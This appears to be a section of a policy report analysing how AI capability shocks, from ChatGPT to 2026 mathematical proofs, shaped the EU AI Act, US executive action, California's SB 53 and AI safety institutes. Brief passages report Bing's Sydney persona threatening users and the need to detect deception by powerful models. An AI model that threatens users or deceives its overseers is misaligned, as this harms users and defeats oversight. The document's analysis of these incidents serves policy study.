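Work on the Act began long before ChatGPT. It had been in motion for more than four years when language models became popular, according to *I advised the EU on its landmark AI Act* (Haber, 2024). The European Commission, which drafts EU laws, published its proposal in April 2021. The proposal regulated AI according to its use, so software for screening job applicants would face strict requirements but a spam filter would not.

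A model that could do both jobs didn't fit this scheme. Uuk (2026) reports in *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters* that the Future of Life Institute and others pointed this out in a public consultation in August 2021. Uuk works for the institute and helped shape the rules that followed. The member states' governments, negotiating in the Council of the EU, then changed their minds about such models more than once.

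| Date | Draft | Treatment of general-purpose AI |
|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | Commission's proposal | No specific rules |
| November 2021 | Council draft under Slovenia | Outside the law unless combined with a high-risk use |
| May 2022 | Council draft under France | Some duties for systems that might have high-risk uses |
| 6 December 2022 | Council's agreed position | Commission to decide later how some high-risk requirements apply |
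| June 2023 | Parliament's position | Direct duties for developers of "foundation models" |
| December 2023 | Final agreement | Basic duties for all general-purpose models, and more for those posing "systemic risk" |

Open Future's *Slovenian presidency proposal to exclude GPAI from scope* (2021) shows that the Slovenian draft mostly exempted general-purpose AI, so Uuk is generous in calling it an early hint that the technology needed its own treatment. France reversed the exemption six months later, as Open Future's *French presidency proposal to include GPAI in scope* (2022) records.

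The governments agreed on their common position six days after ChatGPT's release. ChatGPT can't have prompted the position's section on general-purpose AI, because earlier drafts already contained it, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council adopts its position for future interinstitutional negotiations*. But the governments left the hard part, specifying what developers had to do, for later. The Commission would do that only after consulting people and studying the likely effects, according to the Council of the EU's press release *Council of EU* (2022).

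ChatGPT made that delay harder to defend. Volpicelli (2023), in *ChatGPT broke the EU plan to regulate AI*, wrote that the chatbot had sent rule-makers "back to the drawing board". MLex's *EU will struggle to keep AI rules up to date* objected that governments had been debating such systems before ChatGPT came out. Both were partly right. The debate was not new, but Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter (2024), in *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act*, write that Parliament's position of June 2023 was the first draft to take full account of the new models. That draft wrote duties for their developers into the law itself. Dragoș Tudorache, one of Parliament's lead negotiators, said ChatGPT had revealed a "blind spot", but he had argued for covering such models before its release, as Deccan Herald's *How nations are losing a global race to tackle AI's harms* notes.

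The same shock put the whole Act at risk. By March 2023 it was making agreement harder, according to sources quoted in Inquirer Business' *As AI booms, EU lawmakers wrangle over new rules* (2023). That November, France, Germany and Italy proposed that developers of foundation models should regulate themselves through codes of conduct. One member of Parliament called this "a declaration of war", and GZERO Media's *EU AI regulation efforts hit a snag* reports a warning that the dispute could end progress on the Act. Negotiators settled the dispute on 8 December, after a session that lasted 36 hours according to Gstrein and colleagues.

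It is hard to say how much the dispute delayed the Act. The Act took 32 months from proposal to political agreement, compared with almost four years for the EU's data protection law and 16 months for its Digital Services Act. If ChatGPT delayed the Act, it probably did so by months.

### Which part did the EU postpone?

The Act took effect in stages from August 2024, and its rules for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025. Developers must document their models, give information to companies that build on them, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Developers of the most capable models must also test them for dangerous behaviour, report serious incidents and protect the models from hackers. Uuk reports that the Commission's AI Office, which oversees these rules, employs more than 125 people. From 2 August 2026, the Office can demand changes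 to a model and fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover.

The rules for high-risk uses such as hiring were due to apply the same day. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a delay, and in June 2026 the Parliament and the Council approved it. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products, according to the Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence*.

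So the EU postponed the part that it had been preparing since before 2021, while the part that it had strengthened after ChatGPT began to apply on time. This weakens the idea that more time leads to better preparation. The amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), attributes the postponement to delays in technical standards for high-risk systems and in setting up the national bodies that would check compliance. The EU had spent years preparing the text of the law but still lacked the means to apply it. The general-purpose rules were easier to start because they covered few developers and had one central enforcer.

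Late standards were only one reason for the delay. The Council presented it as part of a wider campaign, begun in 2024, to cut red tape and make Europe more competitive. A government that had lost enthusiasm for a law could also use late standards as an excuse.

### Executive Order 14110

Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. Its main rule for companies required anyone training a model with more than 10^26 operations to tell the government about the training and the results of safety tests. ChatGPT and the events of that spring made the order urgent. Its legal power came from the Defense Production Act of 1950, a Korean War law that lets presidents require information from industry. The order also relied on NIST and the AI risk framework that Congress had mandated before ChatGPT's release.

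The old legal power let Biden issue the order quickly, without a vote in Congress. That also made the order easy to undo, and President Trump revoked it after 448 days. The Commerce Department had proposed a rule in September 2024 to require the reports regularly, but hadn't finished it when Biden left office.

Some parts of the order outlasted it. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares nine sets of rules and commitments on frontier AI, finds that most state bills still use the order's computing threshold as their reference point. Trump's April 2025 guidance to federal agencies kept the chief AI officers that Biden had told them to appoint and required extra checks on high-impact uses of AI. The agencies' public lists of their AI systems also remained, but they originated in an order that Trump signed in December 2020.

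### From SB 1047 to SB 53

California started with much less, since there had been no serious draft legislation on frontier models anywhere in the United States before ChatGPT. State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The legislature passed it that August, and Governor Newsom vetoed it in September. In his veto message, Newsom argued that the bill could give the public "a false sense of security" by covering only the largest and most expensive models, because smaller ones might turn out to be just as dangerous. Much of the AI industry had also lobbied against the bill.

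Newsom then commissioned the expert report that came out in June 2025, and Wiener wrote a narrower bill, SB 53.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed in 2024) | SB 53 (signed in 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Who has duties | Developers, computing providers and auditors | Developers |
| Models covered | Over 10^26 operations and $100 million in computing costs, plus some modified versions | Over 10^26 operations, with more duties for developers earning over $500 million a year |
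| Ability to shut a model down | Required | Not required |
| Outside audits | Required | Optional, but developers must disclose whether they use them |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger |

In his veto message, Newsom objected that the earlier bill left out smaller models. SB 53 leaves them out too, and it adds a revenue test for its heavier duties. A draft would have let the attorney general propose covering smaller developers, but legislators dropped that provision. Cost to the industry therefore seems to explain Newsom's change of position better than his stated reason does. According to CSIS, the strictest state proposals have failed, while laws that resemble what companies already do have passed.

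The extra year still mattered. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, leading AI companies had promised to publish plans for managing severe risks. By 2025 they had written such plans, so a law requiring them added little to what the companies were already doing. SB 53 was signed in September 2025 without a new shock to prompt it, eight months after DeepSeek's R1 came out and seven months before Mythos.

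SB 53 may matter more than its contents suggest if passing a modest law makes it easier to pass a stricter one later. New York adopted a similar law, the RAISE Act, in December 2025, after removing a requirement for outside audits. By June 2026 Illinois had approved a bill, SB 315, that kept such a requirement. But Illinois is only one state, and the alarm over Mythos that spring may have helped the bill pass.

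### The summits and the safety institutes

The first AI Safety Summit took place at Bletchley Park in England on 1 and 2 November 2023. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that the most capable models could cause "catastrophic" harm. A second summit followed in Seoul six months later.

By the third meeting, in Paris in February 2025, the event had become the AI Action Summit. France used it to announce €109 billion of planned investment in AI, and US Vice President JD Vance said he had come to talk about AI's opportunities, not its safety. Neither the United States nor Britain signed the final declaration. India called the next one, in 2026, the AI Impact Summit. CSIS describes the new focus as sovereignty, investment and adoption.

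A summit has no staff or powers of its own, so its purpose can change whenever the host does. The institutes have lasted better. Britain set up a taskforce on frontier models in 2023 with £100 million and turned it into the AI Safety Institute that November. The United States put its own institute inside NIST. In February 2025 the British institute became the AI Security Institute and focused more on crime and national security. That June the American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

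Both institutes continued to test frontier models under their new names. CAISI already had testing agreements with leading developers when Mythos appeared, and it signed more in 2026. An office created in response to one shock was therefore part of the government's preparation for the next. As Downs would have expected, the institutes outlasted the surge of interest that created them, partly because officials could give them a purpose that a new government liked.

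### Does time prepare and do shocks trigger?

| Product | What the shock supplied | What earlier years supplied | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Pressure for direct duties on general-purpose models | The 2021 draft and the Council's 2022 text | Law, with high-risk rules postponed |
| Executive Order 14110 | A president's attention | A 1950 law, and NIST's staff and framework | Revoked, though states reuse its threshold |
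| SB 1047 and SB 53 | The subject and the first bill | Little before 2023, but a lot in 2024 and 2025 | The milder bill is law |
| Summits and institutes | Money, staff and political interest | NIST in the United States, little in Britain | Still running, with new names and aims |

The AI Act fits the idea best. Without the 2021 draft, the EU could not have had a binding law on general-purpose models by 2024, and without ChatGPT that law would probably have left the Commission to work out developers' duties. In California, the shock came first and started the preparation, and the law arrived almost three years later without an obvious trigger.

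A shock may well have created the British institute from almost nothing, but the institute is a testing body with no power to block a model. The EU's new ban on AI systems that undress people in photographs is a better example because it is binding. The Commission's proposal of November 2025 did not include the ban. Around the start of 2026, users of Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, made sexual images of real women and children. Parliament approved the ban on 16 June, and it applies from December 2026. Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules* links the ban directly to the Grok scandal.

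That is very fast for the EU, but legislators didn't have to start a new law. They added the ban to the pending bill to delay the high-risk rules, and the Act already had a list of prohibited practices they could extend. China's 2023 rules on generative AI, another quick response, also reused an existing registry. Preparation can therefore help even with problems it wasn't meant for.

The fight over foundation models in late 2023 shows the opposite danger, that a shock can add a new dispute to a draft already close to agreement. Haber, who ran a company selling AI security, went as far as saying that generative AI "nearly undid" the EU's AI Act. A shock is more likely to help if legislators can settle the new subject separately or leave its details for later. The EU left much of the detail to a voluntary code of practice, which almost a thousand people and organisations helped draft.

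Whether a rule lasts seems to depend less on preparation than on how hard it is to undo. The president revoked Executive Order 14110 with one signature. Delaying part of the AI Act took eight months, a Commission proposal and votes in two institutions, and the rest of the Act stayed in place. The procedures that make laws slow to pass also protect them from later changes. But these are only a few famous cases, and a fair test would include the many forgotten bills of 2023.

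### The cost of haste in Colorado

Legislators who act while public attention is high can pass a law before it is ready. Colorado's legislature took four weeks in the spring of 2024 to pass SB 24-205, the first broad American state law on AI in important decisions such as hiring, lending and housing. It required developers and users of such systems to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination, assess the systems' effects and let people appeal decisions. Governor Jared Polis signed it that May "with reservations" and asked legislators to improve it before it was due to take effect in February 2026.

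Colorado legislators couldn't agree on how to amend the state's AI law. A bill to amend it failed in May 2025. Governor Polis then called a special session for August, mainly about the state budget, where legislators again failed to reach a compromise on AI. They settled for delaying the law's start date to 30 June 2026. In December 2025, Trump criticised Colorado's law by name in his order against state AI laws.

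Colorado's plan to legislate first and fix the details later gave opponents a second chance to fight the law after public attention had moved on. Companies also had to decide whether to spend money complying with rules that might change. But haste may not have been the main problem, since Colorado had already regulated insurers' algorithms in 2021 and its 2024 bill borrowed heavily from one in Connecticut. Connecticut's more cautious approach did not produce a better law in those two years. Its Senate passed its bill in 2024 and again in 2025, but the House let it die both times.

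Like the EU's high-risk rules, which started late despite years of preparation, Colorado's law applies to many ordinary organisations, such as banks, hospitals and employers. SB 53 applies only to a handful of very large companies. The number of organisations that have to comply may explain the delays better than the speed of drafting does.

Haste can also tie a rule too closely to the latest event. An early version of New York's RAISE Act specifically covered "distilled" models, which developers train on the output of a larger model. CSIS thinks legislators probably added this because of DeepSeek's R1. They later removed it, which was sensible, because another technique might produce small, powerful models that the wording would miss. In 2023, MLex worried about politicians rewriting AI laws after every hyped advance. One remedy is to let an agency adjust a rule's scope. The EU's AI Office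 can place a model under the strictest rules even if it is below the Act's threshold of 10^25 operations, though this gives unelected officials more discretion.

### Should anyone rely on warning shots?

Some people who worry about advanced AI expect a smaller disaster to persuade governments before a larger one happens. Holly Elmore, who founded the campaign group PauseAI US, thinks they are mistaken and that hoping for such a disaster is callous. Elmore argues that an event works as a warning only if people already know what it would mean, can recognise it quickly and can see what to do next.

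Elmore imagines an AI system that controls hospital equipment and kills several thousand intensive-care patients. One hospital blames a power cut and another a faulty software update. By the time investigators find the real cause, most people have settled on an explanation or lost interest. ChatGPT did work as a warning for Elmore, who left another career because of it, but Elmore had already spent years thinking about what it would mean for a computer to use language that well.

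The history of the AI Act supports Elmore's view that groundwork is needed, but the groundwork doesn't have to come from campaigners or concern the same danger. Officials wrote the 2021 draft with hiring software and credit scores in mind. One possible reply to Elmore is that advocates who expect warning shots should hold finished proposals in reserve until then and avoid alarming claims that could damage their credibility later. Elmore sees no conflict between this and steady persuasion. Another reply is that accidents are useful mainly to engineers, who can study a real failure in detail, as investigators do after a plane crash.

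Supporters of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants an immediate halt to the development of more capable general AI, have set out what a successful warning shot would need:

- It has to be reasonably likely to happen, and to happen early enough for governments to act.
- It has to be shocking, sudden and outside what people already expected.
- People have to blame AI for it.
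- It has to turn them against further AI development, not make them want more AI.
- Somebody has to have a workable response ready.

They doubt that the events usually proposed as warning shots would be effective. If somebody used AI to design a virus, investigators might never find out, since they still disagree about where COVID-19 came from. People might also want more AI to develop vaccines. A cyberattack would be easier to trace to AI, but many people already expect such attacks, and the obvious response is to buy AI for defence. They conclude that there may well be no effective warning shot, so governments should act now.

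The response to Mythos supports part of this. Much of the official response was to give more defenders access to the model, but the government also briefly restricted two models even though no attack had occurred. The list sets a high bar because its goal is a halt to frontier development. A government needs much less public hostility to AI to require incident reports or outside testing. The Grok scandal met most of the list's conditions and quickly led to a ban, but the ban covers fake sexual images, not loss of control.

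The pseudonymous writer Gwern (2024) makes a more basic objection in *What Is an ‘AI Warning Shot’?*, arguing that a warning shot is "a conclusion, not a fact or observation". By definition, no disaster happened, so one person sees a narrow escape and another sees a minor bug. People who say they will worry after a warning shot mean only that they will be convinced by whatever convinces them. Gwern's example is Sydney, the personality of Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023, which threatened some users. Since it couldn't carry out the threats, people found them funny, Microsoft patched the product, and people got used to it. Gwern compares this to the "normalization of deviance" behind many industrial accidents, in which staff stop worrying about small faults after seeing them cause no harm.

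The Hugging Face attack alarmed some senators but not Trump, which fits Gwern's description quite well. But Gwern's conclusion that there will be no warning shots is too strong, because some legislators did treat the attack as one. Companies also replace their models often, and those models are very good at some tasks and poor at others, so clumsy failures before a serious one are fairly likely.

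Accident reports are also a biased sample, because they include warnings that people ignored but leave out those that prevented a crash. In 1974 a United Airlines crew narrowly missed a hill while approaching an airport near Washington. United warned only its own pilots, and six weeks later a TWA jet crashed on the same approach, killing all 92 people on board. By 1976 the US government had a confidential system for pilots of every airline to report such events, so officials could learn about them before a crash. The incident reports that SB 53 and the AI Act require could do something similar for AI, provided the agencies receiving them decide in advance which incidents would justify stricter rules.

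## What happens if AI progress is slow or hard to see?

If AI improves in small steps, or mostly inside companies, governments may never see a moment as striking as ChatGPT's release. They could still respond to the total change over several years. But research on climate change suggests that people revise their idea of what is normal fairly quickly, which gives some reason to doubt that governments would respond.

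### How people get used to gradual change

*Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception* (Moore, Obradovich and colleagues, 2019) used 2.18 billion tweets to measure how long people keep mentioning unusual weather. The tweets came from about 12.8 million people in the continental United States between March 2014 and November 2016. For each county and week, the researchers counted the tweets about weather and compared the temperature with the 1981–1990 average for that week. Some places and seasons had warmed or cooled more than others since then, so they could compare people who were new to a temperature with people who had experienced it for years.

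In the coldest quarter of the data, unusually cold weeks drew extra comment at first, but this stopped once a county had experienced such weeks for more than five years in a row. Comment on hot, humid weeks faded even faster, though that estimate is less precise. People seemed to judge what was normal by the weather of two to eight years earlier, with the most recent of those years counting most.

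People hadn't become any more comfortable. The researchers also used software to score the mood of tweets that didn't mention the weather, and found that unusual cold and heat still worsened people's mood after five to ten years.

A moving baseline can hide steady warming. Suppose the temperature rises by 0.04°C a year and people compare each year with the average of the years from two to eight years before, weighted equally. That average matches the temperature five years earlier, so each year seems 5 × 0.04 = 0.2°C warmer than normal, whether the warming has lasted ten years or fifty. When Moore and colleagues applied their own weights to 40 simulations of a high-emissions future, temperatures rose far above the 1981–2010 average but stayed only slightly above what people would expect. In 26% of years, the weather was cooler than expected.

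The threshold model, in which pressure builds up until officials act, could fail in a similar way. If officials compare AI with what it could do three years ago, and the gap between AI and policy grows by 1 unit a year, they will always perceive a gap of 3 units. If their threshold for acting is 4, they will never reach it. Faster progress would bring the perceived gap to 4, so slow progress may be harder for governments to handle even though it gives them more time.

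Tweets about the weather are only indirect evidence about policy, though. Moore and colleagues studied only average temperatures and note that people may find it harder to get used to storms, floods and wildfires. They came closest to studying political opinion in a preliminary check, which found that differences between counties in belief in climate change were related to how recent temperatures compared with the moving baseline.

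Even a sudden change may not alter what people believe about its cause. *Record-breaking heat days disproportionately influence heat perceptions* analysed a survey of 1,605 people about the weather of 2022. Each record-hot day where they lived raised their rating of that year's daytime heat by about 0.008 points on a five-point scale, but had no significant effect on their belief in climate change.

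How people see a trend also depends on how it is presented. Residents of Princeton, New Jersey, missed skating on their local lake, which had not frozen over for several winters, so researchers there asked whether people notice a yes-or-no fact more easily than a rising average. In *Binary climate data visuals amplify perceived impact of climate change*, Liu and colleagues (2025) ran experiments with 799 people. Some saw a chart of a town's winter temperatures, and others saw a chart of whether its lake had frozen each year. The two charts reflected equivalent trends, but people who saw the lake chart rated the impact of climate change 0.40 standard deviations higher (95% confidence interval 0.26 to 0.54). If the ratings follow a bell curve, the average person in that group gave a higher rating than about 66% of the other group.

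A follow-up with 398 people suggested why. Those who saw yes-or-no data were more likely to report a sudden shift and agreed more about when it happened, although the underlying change was gradual. *Informing the Boiling Frog*, the researchers' own account of the work, calls this apparent shift an "illusion" and leaves whether it leads to action for future studies.

The same illusion may have made ChatGPT seem like a sudden advance. Developers had been using similar models for months, but most people only discovered that they could have a useful conversation with a computer when they tried ChatGPT. If so, some capability shocks are gradual improvements that pass a point people care about, and slow progress could still produce a few.

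### Was progress becoming invisible?

By early 2025 some observers thought AI had advanced past the point where ordinary users could notice improvements. OpenAI announced its o3 model on 20 December 2024 with large gains on difficult tests, and many mainstream news sites didn't mention it in the following weeks. Lovely (2025) pointed out in *Why AI Progress Is Increasingly Invisible* that several newspapers instead ran headlines about a slowdown.

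The gains were mostly in work that few people do. In June 2023 the best model barely beat chance on the hardest set of PhD-level science questions. By September 2024 OpenAI's o1 scored higher than human experts, and o3 improved on that by 10%. On a test of fixing real software bugs, the top score rose from 4.4% to about 72% in a year. Someone who used a chatbot for recipes would not have noticed these gains, but would have seen it miscount the letters in "strawberry". Lovely feared that politicians would stop paying attention because they couldn't see the improvements for themselves, and would be unprepared when the improvements began to matter.

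Marginal Revolution's *How to think about AI progress* (2025) gives two reasons to expect AI progress to be slow or hard to see. AI is already so good at some tasks that further gains are hard to make. On harder problems, such as those in the biosciences, progress continues but will take years to reach consumers, partly because clinical trials and drug approvals are slow.

The reaction to DeepSeek's R1 complicates Lovely's argument. DeepSeek released R1, a model of the same general kind as o1, twelve days after the essay appeared, and politicians noticed within a week. Anyone could use R1, whereas OpenAI had announced o3 but not yet released it to the public. The muted coverage that December may therefore have been due as much to lack of access as to how hard the progress was to appreciate.

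### GPT-5's reception

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, and it disappointed many people. According to Transformer's *GPT-5’s botched launch has serious consequences*, the software that chose which version of the model answered each question was broken, usage limits were tight, and users disliked the new personality. GPT-5 was also not much bigger than its predecessors, so the large leap its name suggested was never likely.

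That weekend David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, wrote on X that "the Doomer narratives were wrong". *Trump's AI czar plants flag in 'doomer' debate* (Lichtenberg, 2025) reports his argument that no single AI was racing ahead, since leading models had similar scores and kept overtaking one another. Sacks also said that open models offered 80–90% of the capability at 10–20% of the cost, that specialised companies would share the profits, and that AI still needed people to give it context and check its work. He called predictions of mass job losses "as overhyped as AGI itself" (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most of what people can). Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser, went further and wrote that the idea of imminent AGI had been harmful and was "now effectively proven wrong", as *Yes, AI Continues to Make Rapid Progress* reports.

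The impression that GPT-5 marked a slowdown was mistaken. *GPT-5 is no slowdown*, an article in Transformer, quotes Beth Barnes, who runs the testing organisation METR, as saying the model was "somewhat above-trend". People compared GPT-5 with o3, which they had been using for months, rather than with GPT-4 from 2023. Transformer suggested that OpenAI could have avoided the bad headlines by giving the name GPT-5 to o3. The size of a capability shock can therefore depend on what a company calls its products and how many versions it releases in between.

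Sam Altman gave a common defence of releasing AI in stages when he told Congress in May 2023 that institutions "need time to update and adjust" and that gradual releases gave people firsthand experience. Transformer agreed that the policy had mostly worked. But if people reset their expectations as quickly as the Twitter users in Moore's study did, a series of small releases may reassure them as well as inform them.

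It is harder to show that GPT-5's reception changed any policy. Transformer predicted that preparing for advanced AI would seem less urgent, and *GPT-5*, a post on LessWrong, called the launch a "Reverse DeepSeek Moment" that could mislead Washington into poor decisions. But the administration had turned against AI rules months before the launch. Sacks's post, as Lichtenberg describes it, rests more on competition between companies than on a slowdown and doesn't mention GPT-5. In California, Governor Newsom still signed SB 53 less than eight weeks after the release. The launch probably gave opponents of regulation a better argument for what they already wanted.

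The complacency did not last everywhere, either. Eight months later, Mythos alarmed the same administration, and Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* reports that the White House opposed Anthropic's plan to give about 120 organisations access instead of roughly 50. A disappointing release can reduce concern and the next impressive one can revive it, but officials still lost whatever preparation they might have done in those eight months.

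### Models that only their makers use

Outsiders may not see even fast progress inside a company, as happened while OpenAI tested GPT-4. A company can also use an unreleased model to write software or help design the next model, and then there are no customers to complain, no victims to sue and no journalists trying it out.

Lovely called automated AI research the industry's "Holy Grail" because it could speed up progress in everything else. Lovely also quoted Google's chief executive saying in late 2024 that AI generated more than a quarter of the company's new code. If the most important use of AI is making better AI, the products the public sees could be well behind the systems shaping the technology.

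The US government now sees some unreleased models. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reports that the National Security Agency (NSA) examines them more thoroughly than the public knows, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. VandeHei compares this to "a secret regulatory regime" and names no sources for it. If the report is right, officials can respond to hidden capability without making public rules, and outside researchers will undercount those responses.

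### The mathematical results of late 2026

In late 2026, AI made enormous progress that was very hard for outsiders to judge. On 6 October, OpenAI released more than 350 mathematical findings, including a proof of the "quasi-Riemann hypothesis", a weaker form of a famous conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The Straits Times' *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’: Mathematics reels after new OpenAI release* (2026) quotes one mathematician who said the work would have earned a person "an instant Fields Medal", mathematics' best-known prize. Human experts then worked through the proof, and one called its implications "staggering" in Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026).

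In November, Anthropic's Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, and specialists in the proof-checking language Lean verified the result. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Zvi, 2026) quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the field of AI safety, as saying that over three decades this result had been named more often than any other in mathematics as a warning of dangerously advanced AI. He worries that the same methods could work on anything with a definite test of success, including making AI better at building AI. A week before the proof, forecasters expected it in 2035.

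So far, these proofs themselves do not seem to have led to a law, an order or even a prominent hearing. Members of Congress were campaigning in October, and the Riemann proof was only about two weeks old in early December, so it is too early to draw a firm conclusion. But a member of Congress introduced a resolution on AI within two months of ChatGPT's release.

Most encryption relies on mathematical problems that nobody can solve in a reasonable time, so an AI that is very good at mathematics might weaken it. On 30 November, Anthropic announced that unreleased Claude models had found a new theoretical attack on the mathematics behind two of the newest security standards. *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings* (Sabin, 2026) reports that independent cryptographers said the attack would need far more computing power than existing attacks, which are already impractical.

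Two days later the NSA and two other federal offices said that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use", but that there was no immediate and widespread threat. *NSA and Tech Giants Urge Rapid Encryption Upgrades After Undisclosed AI Discoveries* (The Intellectualist, 2026) says the agencies explicitly linked the warning to AI models solving open mathematical problems. The NSA told operators of the most sensitive government networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to encryption that can resist quantum computers, and to find and remove several older methods. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) notes that the NSA still recommends the kind of standard that Claude's attack concerned, so these instructions don't seem to be a reaction to Anthropic's announcement. On 5 December OpenAI and Anthropic said they had independently found weaknesses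 in some of the encryption that protects the internet, and that these did not affect the new standards.

The private response had begun months earlier. VandeHei reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the government they were progressing much faster than expected on mathematics that could help break encryption. They thought they could plausibly break it with enough computing power, though they had not done so. The administration asked them to pause that work, partly for fear that China would steal it. It isn't clear whether all three companies did.

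If VandeHei's account is accurate, these events are fairly strong evidence that hidden capability can prompt a government to act. Voters had no way to try the capability, and officials had been discussing it with the companies since the summer, before the October proofs made headlines. But the NSA was unusually well prepared to respond, because it employs many of the country's best code-breakers, who could understand the mathematics and whose job was already to protect secrets. No comparable office was ready to respond to a proof about prime numbers. The government also issued only guidance and a request, and imposed no new duty on AI developers that the public knows of.

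The Riemann hypothesis also shows that a yes-or-no signal can fail if people don't know what it means. A chart showing whether a lake froze works because everybody knows what ice is. The proof of the hypothesis was about as clear as a signal can be, since people had named it beforehand and a computer could check it, but few politicians knew that a proof about prime numbers was supposed to alarm them.

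### The case against worrying

Slow or hidden progress would matter less if governments regulated AI simply because more people were using it. In *My thoughts on the social response to AI risk*, Matthew Barnett (2023) argued that they would. Barnett expected governments to adopt broad safety rules as companies rolled out more powerful systems, and to tighten those rules as people grew more afraid of losing control. Many stories about AI disasters, Barnett wrote, instead assume an "inattentive humanity" that does nothing until it is too late.

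Barnett had three main reasons. People think ahead and often listen to experts. AI's capabilities will grow "continuously and noticeably over years", which gives researchers time to demonstrate failures. And people naturally care about not being killed by AI. Barnett gave a 60–90% chance that, before 2035, the United States would adopt sensible requirements for detecting deception by the most powerful models.

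Barnett describes an exchange about whether people would soon forget smaller AI accidents. The researcher Marius Hobbhahn had imagined AI incidents that leave the news within days, as an oil spill does. Stefan Schubert replied that people understand oil spills and don't expect them to get much worse, whereas an accident with a new technology that grows more powerful every year would make them fear the next one. If Schubert is right, people may get used to a level of AI risk less easily than to a temperature.

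The record since 2023 partly supports Barnett. As use of AI spread, American states passed more AI laws in 2024 and 2025 without a new shock on ChatGPT's scale. Deepfakes and companion chatbots harmed people, which led to lawsuits and then statutes. Adoption also gives unions, publishers, insurers and parents' groups reasons to lobby year after year, whether or not the latest model impresses them. Even when harm is steady, legislators hear about it as separate cases involving named people, so they may be less likely to overlook it than a slowly rising average.

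Other evidence fits less well. Barnett's clearest sign that society was paying attention was Biden's executive order, which Trump later revoked. The rules that followed everyday harms mostly address those harms. A law about chatbots and children, for example, does little about a model that can break encryption. Wider use also gives more companies and customers something to lose from regulation.

Barnett wrote that the timing of the events of 2023 "strongly suggests" that impressive language models were the main prompt, which concedes a good deal to the other side. Barnett also accepted that society would have little reason to regulate AI if a small team built it in a basement and it affected nobody until the end, but thought that scenario very unlikely. A model that a large company uses only internally falls somewhere between that scenario and a public release, so the argument is strongest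 for AI that spreads widely and weaker for capabilities that companies keep to themselves.

Slow progress also helps without public alarm, because it gives safety researchers time to study today's models, agencies time to hire people and standards bodies time to finish their work. Barnett worried more about hasty rules than about having none, citing a 1998 American copyright law that made it illegal to bypass digital locks. Some critics say the law discouraged cryptography research around the world while doing little to protect music and films. A government that uses the extra time might avoid such mistakes.

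### What are extra years worth?

A simple calculation shows how much the value of preparation depends on getting a chance to act. Suppose preparation, such as draft laws and trained staff, starts at zero and rises by 10 points a year towards 100, but counts only when a policy window opens. If a window opens in year 5, preparation has reached 50 points and adds 0.5 to the score. A score of 1.0 is therefore equivalent to one window with full preparation.

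- Five years with windows in years 2 and 5 score 0.2 + 0.5 = 0.7.
- Ten years with a single window at the end score 1.0.
- Ten years with no window score 0.

The extra five years could raise the score by 0.3 or lower it by 0.7. The late window therefore needs at least a 70% chance of opening for the ten-year path to do as well on average as the five-year path.

These results depend heavily on the assumptions. The first calculation adds the two early windows together, although the second may partly repeat the work of the first. If each window counts only the preparation done since the last one, the five-year path scores 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.5. Preparation may also decay as staff leave and drafts go out of date. If a fifth of the existing preparation is lost each year before the new 10 points are added, the total is 18 points after two years, 33.6 after five and only 44.6 after ten.

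| Assumption | Five years, windows in years 2 and 5 | Ten years, one window in year 10 | Ten years, no window |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windows add up and preparation lasts | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Each window counts only new preparation | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Windows add up, but a fifth of preparation decays each year | 0.52 | 0.45 | 0 |

With that much decay, the shorter path does better even if the late window is certain. Preparation may decay quickly in AI, since a rule written for the chatbots of 2023 can be a poor fit for the agents of 2026.

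The frequency of windows matters as well. Suppose a window has the same chance, *p*, of opening in any year, and preparation doesn't decay. The expected score over *N* years is then

0.1 × *p* × (1 + 2 + … + *N*) = 0.05 × *p* × *N* × (*N* + 1).

That comes to 1.5*p* over five years and 5.5*p* over ten. If windows open in two years out of five on the fast path, *p* is 0.4 and the expected score is 0.6. The slow path matches this if *p* is about 0.11, or one window every nine years. Slow progress would have to make windows almost three quarters less frequent to cancel out the average benefit of the extra years. This favours longer timelines, but the slow path is also riskier, because with *p* at 0.11 there is roughly a 31% chance that no window opens in ten years.

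Forethought's argument that governments will be better prepared in 2045 than in 2027 therefore needs a second premise, that something will make them use the preparation. Elections, lawsuits and foreign crises can open windows too, so *p* wouldn't fall to zero even if AI never surprised anyone again. The calculation also leaves out work that doesn't need a window. Technical safety research is useful whether or not a legislature acts, and agencies can use their existing powers without a new law, as the Commerce Department did with Mythos. Extra years help people doing that kind of work more than they help people waiting to pass a statute.

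### Making action depend less on surprise

Legislators can use a window well by passing rules that take effect automatically later. Under SB 53 and the EU's AI Act, duties start when a model's training uses a set amount of computation, even if the model is less capable than expected. But computation is an imperfect guide to ability, and GPT-5 improved on earlier models without being much bigger. A capability threshold would instead start a duty when a model passes a test, such as finding a certain kind of software flaw without help.

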